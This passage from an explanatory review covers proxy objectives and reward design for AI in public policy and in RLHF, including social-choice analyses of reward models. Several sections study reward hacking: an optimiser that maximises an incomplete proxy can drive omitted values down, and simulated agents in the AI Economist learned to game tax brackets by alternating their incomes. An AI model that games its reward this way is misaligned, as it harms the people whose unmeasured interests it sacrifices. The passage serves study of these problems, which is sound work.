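Then the system ends up below any given level of value, however low, if the omitted attribute's minimum possible value is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the designer put in the reward, as long as the list is incomplete and the reward never changes.

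Relaxing the assumptions leads to two remedies. One is to make the system leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any increase in the reward is a real gain. This is hard because the designer has to protect many attributes without being able to list them.

The other remedy is to update the reward as the system works. This doesn't help if the system wastes resources, because it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue before anyone reacted. If the system is efficient, the designer can reward the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, and replace them when that changes. At the start of the example, a unit of resources adds seven times as much value in revenue or engagement as in diversity or well-being, so the designer should reward revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, a unit adds the same value in each,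 and the designer should stop. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome in the model.

### A 2026 criticism of the model

Neth accepts that optimising a proxy tends to end badly but thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first condition is the wrong explanation. The condition is too weak in one way. Suppose we value the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can be negative, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. If both start at 2, the total is 4. A program that maximises happiness alone drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so the total rises slightly. The condition holds, but there is no overall loss because beauty cannot fall below zero.

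The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that has a lowest possible level. Surely optimising a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that any attainable world in which it fell to its minimum would be worse than today's. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, today's total is 6. No attainable world without beauty totals more than 4.25, so the condition holds and maximising happiness eventually makes things worse.

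This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but an official can still use it to ask whether a school in which the weakest pupils learned nothing would be worse than the present one, however high its pass rate. If so, nobody should maximise the pass rate indefinitely. The condition concerns only where the optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins, so modest use of a target may still help.

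Neth also doubts the remedies. To keep updating the reward as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest, a designer must measure every attribute and its effect on overall value, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse requires only a rough sense of whether they are improving, but the harm may appear late or have another cause.

### Proxies that cannot be gamed

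In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimising a proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy hackable if it scores one course of action above another when the true reward scores them in the opposite order. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. Any plan with a higher score cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, which makes up for the lost value if it leaves out the kitchen.

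That second proxy is safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. For example, a plan that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten has an expected proxy score of 0.9, while always cleaning only the attic scores 1. But the first plan is worth 1.9 to the owner, and the second is worth 1.

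Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. If the system must choose from a finite list of policies that differ in what they do, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. A ministry choosing among five prepared budgets may therefore be able to use a simplified measure safely, while a program that can adjust every tax rate by any amount probably can't.

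Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies in the wrong order, including pairs that no realistic training process would come across. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and co-authors. Their definition considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some existing policy, and counts one as hackable if fully optimising it yields less true reward than that policy does. This is closer to what a government wants to know, which is whether pursuing the target would leave people worse off than they are now.

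### Training on the right objective

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that training a program on the designer's objective can produce worse results, even judged by that objective. This can happen even when the designer has left nothing out and knows exactly how much each kind of error matters. The working paper has not gone through peer review.

Their main application is the detection of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case is far worse than a false alarm, so engineers often make missed cases count more during training. Autor and colleagues used a ratio of 99 to 1 and compared two methods. The first trained the program with those weights. The second trained it without them, so that it simply estimated probabilities, and applied the weights to its estimates afterwards. In the case of two possible diagnoses, the adjustment turns an estimated probability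 *q* into

$$\frac{99q}{99q+(1-q)}.$$

An estimate of 5 per cent becomes 84 per cent, so the program flags a patient who probably does not have pneumonia but needs checking.

Autor and colleagues ran each method five times on each task. They also tested a different kind of program on two standard collections of labelled photographs, giving extra weight to cats in one and maple trees in the other. The table shows the average weighted error on new images.

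| Condition or object given extra weight | Weights used in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

In every row except infiltration, the worst run with later adjustment beat the best run with weighted training. The effect on final decisions was smaller. A weighted score for correct classification rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change for an enlarged heart or infiltration.

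Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things that training rewards: learning to tell images apart and choosing what to report. The weights reward the right choice of report but can weaken the incentive to learn. Without weights, a program that learns to separate patients with a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia from those with an 80 per cent chance will report very different numbers for the two groups. With weights of 99 to 1, its best reports are 96 and 99.7 per cent, so training rewards it little for learning the difference.

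The designer still has to use the weights somewhere, because weighted training did much better than unweighted training with no later adjustment. The evidence also covers only image classification, and a program that acts over time, such as one that sets taxes, may behave differently.

A ministry that has to guess which households are poor could easily try the method. It could train a program to estimate each household's chance of being below the poverty line, without telling the program which mistakes matter more. If the ministry thinks missing a poor household is nine times as bad as paying one that isn't poor, it would then pay every household with a chance above 10 per cent. A later government that put the ratio at four to one could raise the threshold to 20 per cent without retraining the program.

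## Software trained to set taxes and share out income

Two research groups have let software choose a policy, whereas a ministry that trains a program to estimate poverty still decides for itself whom to pay. Salesforce, an American software company, trained a program to set income taxes so as to maximise a formula written by the program's designers. DeepMind trained one to share out the proceeds of an investment so as to maximise votes.

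### Equality times productivity

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained their tax-setter to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins that *N* workers own. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. If worker *i* has *x*ᵢ coins after taxes and transfers, the score is

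$$\left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\right)\times\sum_i x_i,\qquad \text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2N\sum_i x_i}.$$

The first factor is 1 when all workers have the same and 0 when one of them owns everything.

Multiplying out the formula shows which welfare weights it contains. With four workers, ranked from poorest to richest, the score equals

$$2x_1+\tfrac{4}{3}x_2+\tfrac{2}{3}x_3+0\cdot x_4.$$

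An extra coin for the poorest worker adds 2 to the score, and an extra coin for the richest adds nothing. Because every outcome has a single score, these weights cannot produce the cycles that Sher found. But the weights depend only on a worker's rank, so the poorest worker's weight is 2 whether she is slightly worse off than the next worker or destitute. The formula also leaves out effort, so if longer hours made everyone one coin richer, the score would rise even if all four would have preferred the time off.

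The workers live on a small grid, where they collect wood and stone, trade with one another and earn coins by building houses. In the 2020 version, the least skilled of the four earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earns 22.2. The workers learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to get as many coins as they can for as little effort as possible. The less skilled workers come to gather materials and sell them to the most skilled, who builds, although nobody programmed them to specialise.

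Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the tax-setter picks a rate for each of seven income brackets, which are copied from the US federal tax system. At the end of the year, it shares out the revenue equally. It has data on what workers earn and own, but not on their skill or effort.

The tax-setter and the workers both learn by trial and error, which makes training unstable. Early on, the tax-setter may set taxes so high that work does not pay, and workers who face such taxes may never learn to do anything useful. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the workers without taxes, then gradually raised the highest permitted rate from 10 to 100 per cent.

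### Results against the Saez formula

The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, the general version of the top-rate formula in the section on welfare weights. The learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than those set by the formula. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered output by 11 per cent.

That comparison somewhat favours the program, because the Saez formula needs welfare weights and Zheng and colleagues gave it weights inversely proportional to income rather than those implied by equality times productivity. In a longer version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used whichever estimate of workers' response to tax gave the Saez formula its best score. The program's lead was then 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten.

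They also tested a much simpler economy, in which 100 workers choose their hours once and never trade. The Saez formula gives the best possible taxes there, and the program found almost the same ones. The program's advantage in the larger economy must come from something the formula leaves out, and trade between workers seems to be a large part of it. When the tax on high incomes rises, the best builder buys less wood and stone, so their prices fall and the two least skilled workers earn less, even though their incomes are far below the bracket whose rate rose.

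The formula can account for this effect only through *e*, which measures how strongly earnings respond to tax. A standard statistical estimate put *e* at about 0.87, but the formula worked best when Zheng and colleagues set it to about 3. With *a* = 1.5 and no weight on top earners, as in the earlier example, this increase in *e* would lower the best top rate from 43 to 18 per cent.

The choice of objective also affected which of the older systems did better. Zheng and colleagues tried a second objective, an average of workers' well-being that gives low earners more weight. The Saez formula always beat the US federal schedule on that measure but often lost to it on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

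### How the simulated workers avoided tax

Suppose the tax is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 10 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. If she earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, she pays only 60.

Simulated workers learned on their own to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. They did this under the Saez taxes and the learned taxes, both of which charged lower rates in some of the higher brackets, but not under the US schedule, where rates only go up. The learned taxes still scored best, because the tax-setter had trained alongside workers who were looking for such tricks. This is an advantage of simulation, since a designer who derives taxes from a one-year model cannot notice the problem.

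### From simulated workers to people

Zheng and colleagues also tested one of the learned tax schedules on people recruited online and paid according to how well they did in the game. The schedule lost its lead over the Saez formula, scoring about the same on equality times productivity, but it beat all the other tax systems on a measure of well-being that gives poorer players more weight.

Zheng and colleagues removed trading from the version of the game for people because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. This may explain why the software lost its lead over the Saez formula, which had failed to allow for trade. They also divided the tax bracket limits by three because people produced less than the simulated workers. People behaved differently too, for instance by blocking one another's way to the wood and stone.

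Changing the players and a few rules can remove the 16 per cent advantage, so there is little reason to expect it to survive in an economy where people can also save, emigrate or hide income. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use in real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) adds that the method depends on accurate simulators and can settle on an inferior policy without any sign of it. A finance minister would also have trouble defending the results. One learned schedule taxes incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and the brackets on either side most lightly, and Zheng and colleagues concede that they cannot give an intuitive explanation for schedules like this.

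### Training on votes

In DeepMind's *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained software to find a way of sharing out money that most players would vote for, without giving it a formula for fairness.

Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. In every round one player receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same smaller amount (or also 10, in one version). Each player decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players. Koster and colleagues started with three rules from political philosophy:

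- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets an equal share.
- **Libertarian:** everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** shares depend on the fraction of their own coins that people put in.

Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the other three players each put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins.

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each other player gets |
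|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a drawback. Under equal shares, a coin put into the fund returns only 0.4 coins to its giver, so contributions fall from round to round. The libertarian rule removes this problem but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in the example gets back less than she put in, and richer players in the experiment, unlike the others, did not learn to contribute more.

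To search for a better rule, Koster and colleagues used about 4,000 records of earlier play to train simulated players that contributed and voted like people. They then trained the software to win these players' votes, tested its rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

The rule the software found is close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It is simple enough to draw as a two-dimensional chart because the software had no memory of players' past behaviour.

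### The vote

The main experiments involved 4,776 people. In the voting experiments, players tried the learned rule for ten rounds and a rival for another ten, without knowing who or what had designed either. They then voted on which to use in a final, paid stage. Each of the four votes added 25 percentage points to the chance that the rule it supported would be used, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly.

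| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on purely selfish simulated players | 421 of 736 | 57.2% |

The learned rule's narrowest win was over the liberal egalitarian rule. When starting amounts were most unequal, it got only 47.4 per cent of the votes against that rule, which is not reliably different from a tie. In a separate test with 244 players, the learned rule won 62.4 per cent of the votes against human referees, who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they won.

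This is good evidence that software can find a popular rule for a small, well-defined game, but weaker evidence about taxes. Players knew they had received their starting coins by chance, whereas many people believe they have earned their income and might vote differently about sharing it. The bonus was also small, since the whole session paid at most £8.

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Saetra and colleagues (2022) object to the name "Democratic AI" and call the method experimental economics coupled with machine learning. The objection seems fair because players chose between two finished rules but could not propose, debate or amend one. Koster and colleagues describe their method as a way to develop policies, and they want elected representatives to decide whether to adopt them.

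### What happens to a minority

Salesforce's designers took a formula as given, and DeepMind's took majority approval. Neither guarantees that a minority keeps its real income. The table shows three possible changes to four people's incomes, assuming that everyone votes for whichever outcome pays them more.

| Incomes before | Incomes after | Vote for the change | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
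| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2, 11, 11, 11 | 3 to 1 | falls from 40 to 26 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 7, 26, 32, 41 | 3 to 1 | rises from 66.7 to 70 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 11, 21, 31, 31 | 3 to 1 | rises from 66.7 to 70.7 |

The formula blocks the first change, in which three people gain a little by nearly ruining the fourth, but a majority would accept it. Both methods allow the second change, in which the poorest person loses 30 per cent of her income, because the other three gain enough. Both also allow the third, in which the richest person loses almost a quarter and total income falls.

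Richer players were the minority in the DeepMind game. When starting amounts were unequal and the alternative was the libertarian rule, 339 of 441 poorer players voted for the learned rule, but only 32 of 147 richer players did. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious here because the disadvantaged also outnumber the advantaged in real income distributions, and they suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective.

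The experiment with selfish simulated players suggests that a minority is safe without explicit protection when the majority needs its contributions. Software trained on those players gave most of the fund to the three poorer people. When real people played under this rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and the rule lost the vote. The majority therefore had a reason to treat the richer player reasonably well. It would have no such reason to look after a minority with nothing to contribute, such as people too ill to work. A designer who wants to protect them has to include that protection in the specification, for example by ruling out any policy that pushes someone's income below its starting level.

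### Learned mechanisms since 2022

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research that has followed. The firmest results are for auctions, because economists have proved which design earns the seller the most in some cases. The program RegretNet rediscovers those designs, and it also finds auctions that earn more than any earlier ones in cases where nobody knows the best design. Most taxes have no proven best design to check results against. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that results from simulations are only as good as the model behind them.

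The same review describes a program that could reward or punish players in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other. The program rewarded cooperation at first. As cooperation spread, it had to give out more rewards, and it switched to punishing betrayal. A later version of the AI Economist weighed deaths against unemployment in a simulated Covid-19 pandemic.

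Some newer simulations replace the purpose-built workers with language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and co-authors gave up to 100 simulated workers backgrounds based on US census statistics and used another language model to propose tax rates. They report higher social welfare than under the Saez formula. These workers can have more varied aims than collecting coins, but a simulated nurse's reaction to a tax rise is not evidence of how real nurses react.

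### The Social Welfare Function Leaderboard

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (October 2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues tested how 20 language models share things out when nobody has trained them to. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models. Each model had to hand out questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of very different ability. The questions came in 63 sequences of 50 and tested either mathematics or the ability to combine facts from several sources. If a recipient got a question wrong, the allocating model could pass it to another.

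The score is again a product, (1 − Gini) × return on investment. Shi and colleagues treat each question as a job opportunity, so the Gini coefficient measures how unequally the allocator spreads the questions. The return is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depends on their length. Shi and colleagues also tried some simple rules that don't need a language model.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
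|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

The first two rules scored higher than every model, and choosing at random scored higher than 15 of the 20. A model's popularity as a chatbot did not predict its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 shared first place in a public ranking of chatbots but came 19th and 13th here. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency even when it leads to severe inequality. Limiting the length of a model's answers strengthened this tendency, while threats or temptations in the instructions made its choices fairer but less efficient.

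That last finding matters most for anyone considering such a model to allocate benefits, since a few words in the instructions can change who gets what. The ranking deserves less trust. Shi and colleagues say that multiplying the two measures heavily penalises an efficient but deeply unequal strategy, yet the rule with a fairness of only 0.25 outscored all 20 models. Because the measures are multiplied, four times the efficiency makes up for a quarter of the fairness. A model that made a different trade-off would get a low score even if its choices were perfectly consistent. The recipients were also programs, and the "welfare" they received was more work, so no one's actual welfare depended on the outcome.

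### Can a reward express the goal at all?

All these projects assume that some numerical reward captures what the designer wants. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined that assumption in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered the usual kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. A policy is a plan that names an action for every situation. One way to state a goal is to list which policies are acceptable. A reward expresses that goal if all the acceptable policies get the same total reward and every other policy gets less.

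Abel and colleagues proved that some goals have no such reward, including some stated as rankings of policies or of sequences of events. They also gave efficient algorithms that take a goal and an environment and either construct a suitable reward or correctly report that none exists. The algorithms work because a policy's total is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, so each requirement ("this policy must beat that one") is a linear inequality. Standard methods can solve a set of linear inequalities or show that it has no solution.

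The number of policies could still be a problem, since 20 regions with two possible actions in each give more than a million. But the algorithm only has to compare acceptable policies with unacceptable ones that differ in a single region. If an unacceptable policy were among the best, we could change an acceptable policy into it one region at a time without lowering the total. The first unacceptable policy along the way would then tie with the acceptable one just before it.

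### Treating two regions alike

Suppose software decides first whether the North gets an energy grant and then whether the South does. The goal is to treat both regions alike, so either both or neither should get a grant. The designer can attach any reward to each decision. For example, the rewards might be 5 for giving the North a grant and 2 for refusing it one, and 4 for giving the South a grant and 3 for refusing it one.

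| North | South | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | 5 + 4 = 9 | Yes |
| Refuse | Refuse | 2 + 3 = 5 | Yes |
| Grant | Refuse | 5 + 3 = 8 | No |
| Refuse | Grant | 2 + 4 = 6 | No |

The two acceptable policies total 14, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two totals are equal whatever the rewards are, because each pair of policies uses each of the four rewards once. If both acceptable policies scored more than both unacceptable ones, the first pair would have the higher total, which is impossible. Allowing the acceptable policies to score differently from each other does not help, and neither does counting later rewards for less. Counting them for less shrinks the South's rewards by the same factor in all four rows, so the totals stay equal.

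Abel and colleagues give a related example in which three of the four policies are acceptable. If all three score 10, the same arithmetic means the fourth must also score 10. The weaker requirement can be met in this case, because a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, in both places, gives the acceptable policies scores of 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one a score of 0.

Memory removes the obstacle in the case of the two regions. If the software's description of the situation includes what it decided for the North, "South, after a grant to the North" and "South, after a refusal to the North" become different situations, and the designer can reward them differently. A reward of 1 for repeating the earlier decision, and 0 for everything else, gives both equal treatments a total of 1 and both unequal ones a total of 0. (Making a single decision about both regions at once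 would work too.)

Remembering every decision quickly becomes impractical. By the last of 20 regions there are 524,288 possible histories, and Abel and colleagues doubt that software could learn well from rewards that depend on the whole past. But to treat all the regions alike, the software needs to remember only its first decision. If it gets a reward of 1 each time it repeats that decision, treating all 20 regions alike earns 19 and anything else earns less.

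The AI Economist's simulation keeps a running count of each worker's coins, available to the tax-setting software, and its objective needs no other record of the past. A promise that nobody's real income will fall requires a record of each household's income when the promise was made. Suppose two households both have £100 a week today, but one had £80 when the government made its promise and the other had £120, and prices have not changed. A reward based only on current incomes treats them identically, so it cannot penalise the second household's loss. If the software also stores each household's starting income, adjusted for the prices that household pays, the designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for every household whose income has fallen below that level.

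## Language models trained on pooled human judgements

A designer can only penalise each household whose income falls if they can define a loss. Chatbot developers have the vaguer goal of giving people the answers they want, and they usually use people's judgements to define it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A program called a reward model learns to give responses scores that predict these choices. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

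If annotators want different things, fitting one score to all their choices is a kind of election. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual method treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Developers therefore apply a voting rule without ever having to choose one.

### The voting rule inside the reward

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A, B and C. Sixty of them rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 40 rank B first, C second and A third. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But a Borda count with two points for first place and one for second gives A 120 points, B 140 and C 40, so B wins.

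The standard reward model agrees with the Borda count. It assumes that the share of people who prefer response *y* to response *z* depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}.$$

Training a Bradley–Terry model means finding the rewards that make the annotators' choices most likely. If we set C's reward to 0, the best-fitting rewards are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. With these rewards, the model predicts that 42 per cent of people prefer A to B, but 60 per cent do.

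At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The model predicts that A wins 42 of 100 comparisons with B and 78 of 100 with C, for a total of 120. A actually won 60 against each, which is also 120. A response with more wins must have a higher reward, and its number of wins is its Borda score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for RLHF, although versions of it are much older. It has three main conditions:

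- The reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others.
- There are enough comparisons to know what share of people prefer each response to each other one.
- The developer picks the pairs for comparison at random.

B is a reasonable winner here, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours widely acceptable responses, and that critics think this rewards blandness. Technical decisions can also change the winner without anyone noticing, which is a more serious problem. For example, some developers replace the annotators' separate answers with the majority's answer before training. With that change, A wins both its comparisons and comes first.

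Near-duplicates can have the same effect. Suppose the sample contains four slightly different versions of A, and people are evenly split between any two of them. Each version now gets 270 points and B gets 260, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a realistic problem because a language model may well produce several versions of its most likely answer. One remedy is to give clusters of similar responses less weight, but somebody then has to decide what counts as similar.

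Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer responses that don't discuss the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and hurts poorer ones a lot. With only two responses, the Borda count and majority rule give the same result, so switching between them would not help.

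### Agreement with everyone, and with the majority

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two tests from voting theory to reward models. The first, Arrow's unanimity condition, requires that a response everyone prefers to another get the higher reward. The second requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it does.

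A reward model that can score each response separately passes the first test, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda score. Real reward models must also score responses that no annotator has seen, so they calculate the reward from features of the text. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results.

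For example, suppose the features are the number of words of technical detail and the number of words of practical advice. Seventy annotators prefer the response with more words in total, and the other 30 prefer the one with fewer words of technical detail.

| Response | Technical words | Advice words | Best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 1.146 |
| B | 70 | 20 | 0.802 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0.104 |
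| D | 9 | 2 | 0.101 |

Everyone prefers D to C, because D has more words in total and less technical detail. But the best fit gives each technical word a reward of 0.0104 and each advice word 0.0036, so C scores higher than D. The best fit also fails the majority test, since giving every word the same reward would have matched the majority on all six pairs.

The fit goes wrong because C and D are so similar that ordering them correctly barely improves it. Responses differ much more in the comparisons involving A and B, so those comparisons largely determine both weights. Ge and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry model can fail in this way, as can a broad class of other methods that penalise wrong predictions. They also proved that a linear rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair must sometimes fail the first test.

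Their alternative first ranks responses by how many others each one beats in a majority vote. It then fills the places in the final ranking one by one, accepting a response only if some linear reward can put it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The method passes both tests if a linear reward can represent each annotator's own ranking.

### What it costs to pass the tests

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that more flexible reward models can still fail. Polynomials of any fixed degree can fail both tests, and small neural networks can fail the first. The choice of comparison data offers a partial remedy. If the comparisons cover every direction of difference equally, and the two responses always differ by the same amount, a linear reward passes the unanimity test under suitable assumptions, though it can still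 fail the majority test.

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the unanimity test matters even though large groups of annotators rarely agree completely, because the voters could instead be a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model that fails the test could then give a higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how much correction a linear reward needs to pass both tests. Suppose three responses have a single feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order, so it can never put the middle one first. But if the weight is 1 and the middle response gets a correction of 1.001, its reward is 2.001 and it comes first. Nasipuri and colleagues use linear programming, a method for optimising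 under linear constraints, to find the smallest total correction that lets the reward pass. They break any cycle in the majority preferences by dropping some of them, but keep every unanimous preference.

The corrections apply only to responses in the data, so a developer cannot use them on new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore designed a second method that also penalises the linear part for each pair it ranks wrongly. On one set of real preferences, the resulting linear reward violated 16 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the standard one. This is a useful improvement, but the method does not guarantee that the reward will respect all such preferences.

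*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines the effect of giving a reward model more features. Suppose two thirds of people prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. If the model cannot distinguish 1 from 3, it has to give them equal rewards and misses the preference between them. If it can distinguish all three, it still cannot fit the preferences perfectly because they form a cycle. Response 1 would have to score 0.69 more than 2, 2 score 0.69 more than 3, and 3 score 0.69 more than 1.

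Dong and colleagues divide the reward model's error into a part from missing distinctions and a part from such contradictions. More features reduce the first part but can increase the second. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, including ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features. In principle, extra features need not make the best possible fit worse, because the model could leave them unused. In the example, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward with or without the extra features, which illustrates that more detail cannot remove a genuine disagreement.

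One way to handle a cycle is to stop giving each response a single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains the language model so that, on average, people like its responses at least as much as any other model's. The trained model would produce each response in this cycle a third of the time. In the example with 60 and 40 annotators, it would always produce A.

### Limits on harm in impact space

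A developer may also want to limit how much any person or group can lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this when each person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features.

They summarise a system by its impact, a list with one number for each feature. The number says how much more of that feature the system's choices deliver, on average, than a coin toss between the two options would. If *θ*ₙ lists how much person *n* values each feature and *ψ* is the system's impact, that person's welfare is *θ*ₙ·*ψ*. The developer's problem is then

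$$\max_{\psi}\;\sum_n w_n\,\theta_n\cdot\psi\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta_n\cdot\psi\ge b_n\ \text{for every }n,$$

where *w*ₙ is the person's welfare weight and *b*ₙ is the lowest welfare the developer will accept for them. The achievable impacts form a shape with flat sides and no dents, so this is a linear programme. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that for every impact inside the shape there is a single setting of the model that produces it, while settings can come as close as the developer likes to those on its edge.

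Suppose a system makes two decisions for a population that is 75 per cent urban and 25 per cent rural. Choosing P instead of Q is worth 4 to each urban resident and −8 to each rural one. Choosing R instead of S is worth 2 to everyone. Compared with deciding by coin toss, always choosing P or always choosing R is worth half these amounts on average.

| Policy | Urban welfare | Rural welfare | Average |
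|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose P and R | 3 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Choose P 62.5% of the time and R always | 1.5 | 0 | 1.125 |

The first policy has the highest average overall, and the second has the highest average among policies that leave rural residents at least as well off as a coin toss would. This limit works like raising the rural group's welfare weight from 0.25 to 0.375, which makes P and Q equally good. To promise that nobody will lose, the baseline would have to be people's current welfare instead of a coin toss, and one of the variants that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe allows this.

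The approach was tested on people's choices about who should get a donated kidney, which charities should get surplus food, whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and which chatbot responses were better. The chatbot data, called Community Alignment, covered 2,387 annotators. Some of them were worse off than under a coin toss, both when the system maximised average welfare and under standard RLHF. The limits prevented this, but stricter limits reduced average welfare more. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people. All these gains and losses were calculated from estimated preferences, and nobody measured whether the annotators' lives got better or worse.

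### Are people's preferences linear?

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the linearity assumption by adding the square of each feature, which let the model represent preferences such as valuing the first extra year of a patient's life more than the tenth. They then compared how well the models with and without the squared terms predicted held-out choices.

| Data | Choices per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, with squares | Welfare lost by assuming linearity |
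|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| Surplus food | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.9% |
| Car crashes | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 4.0% |

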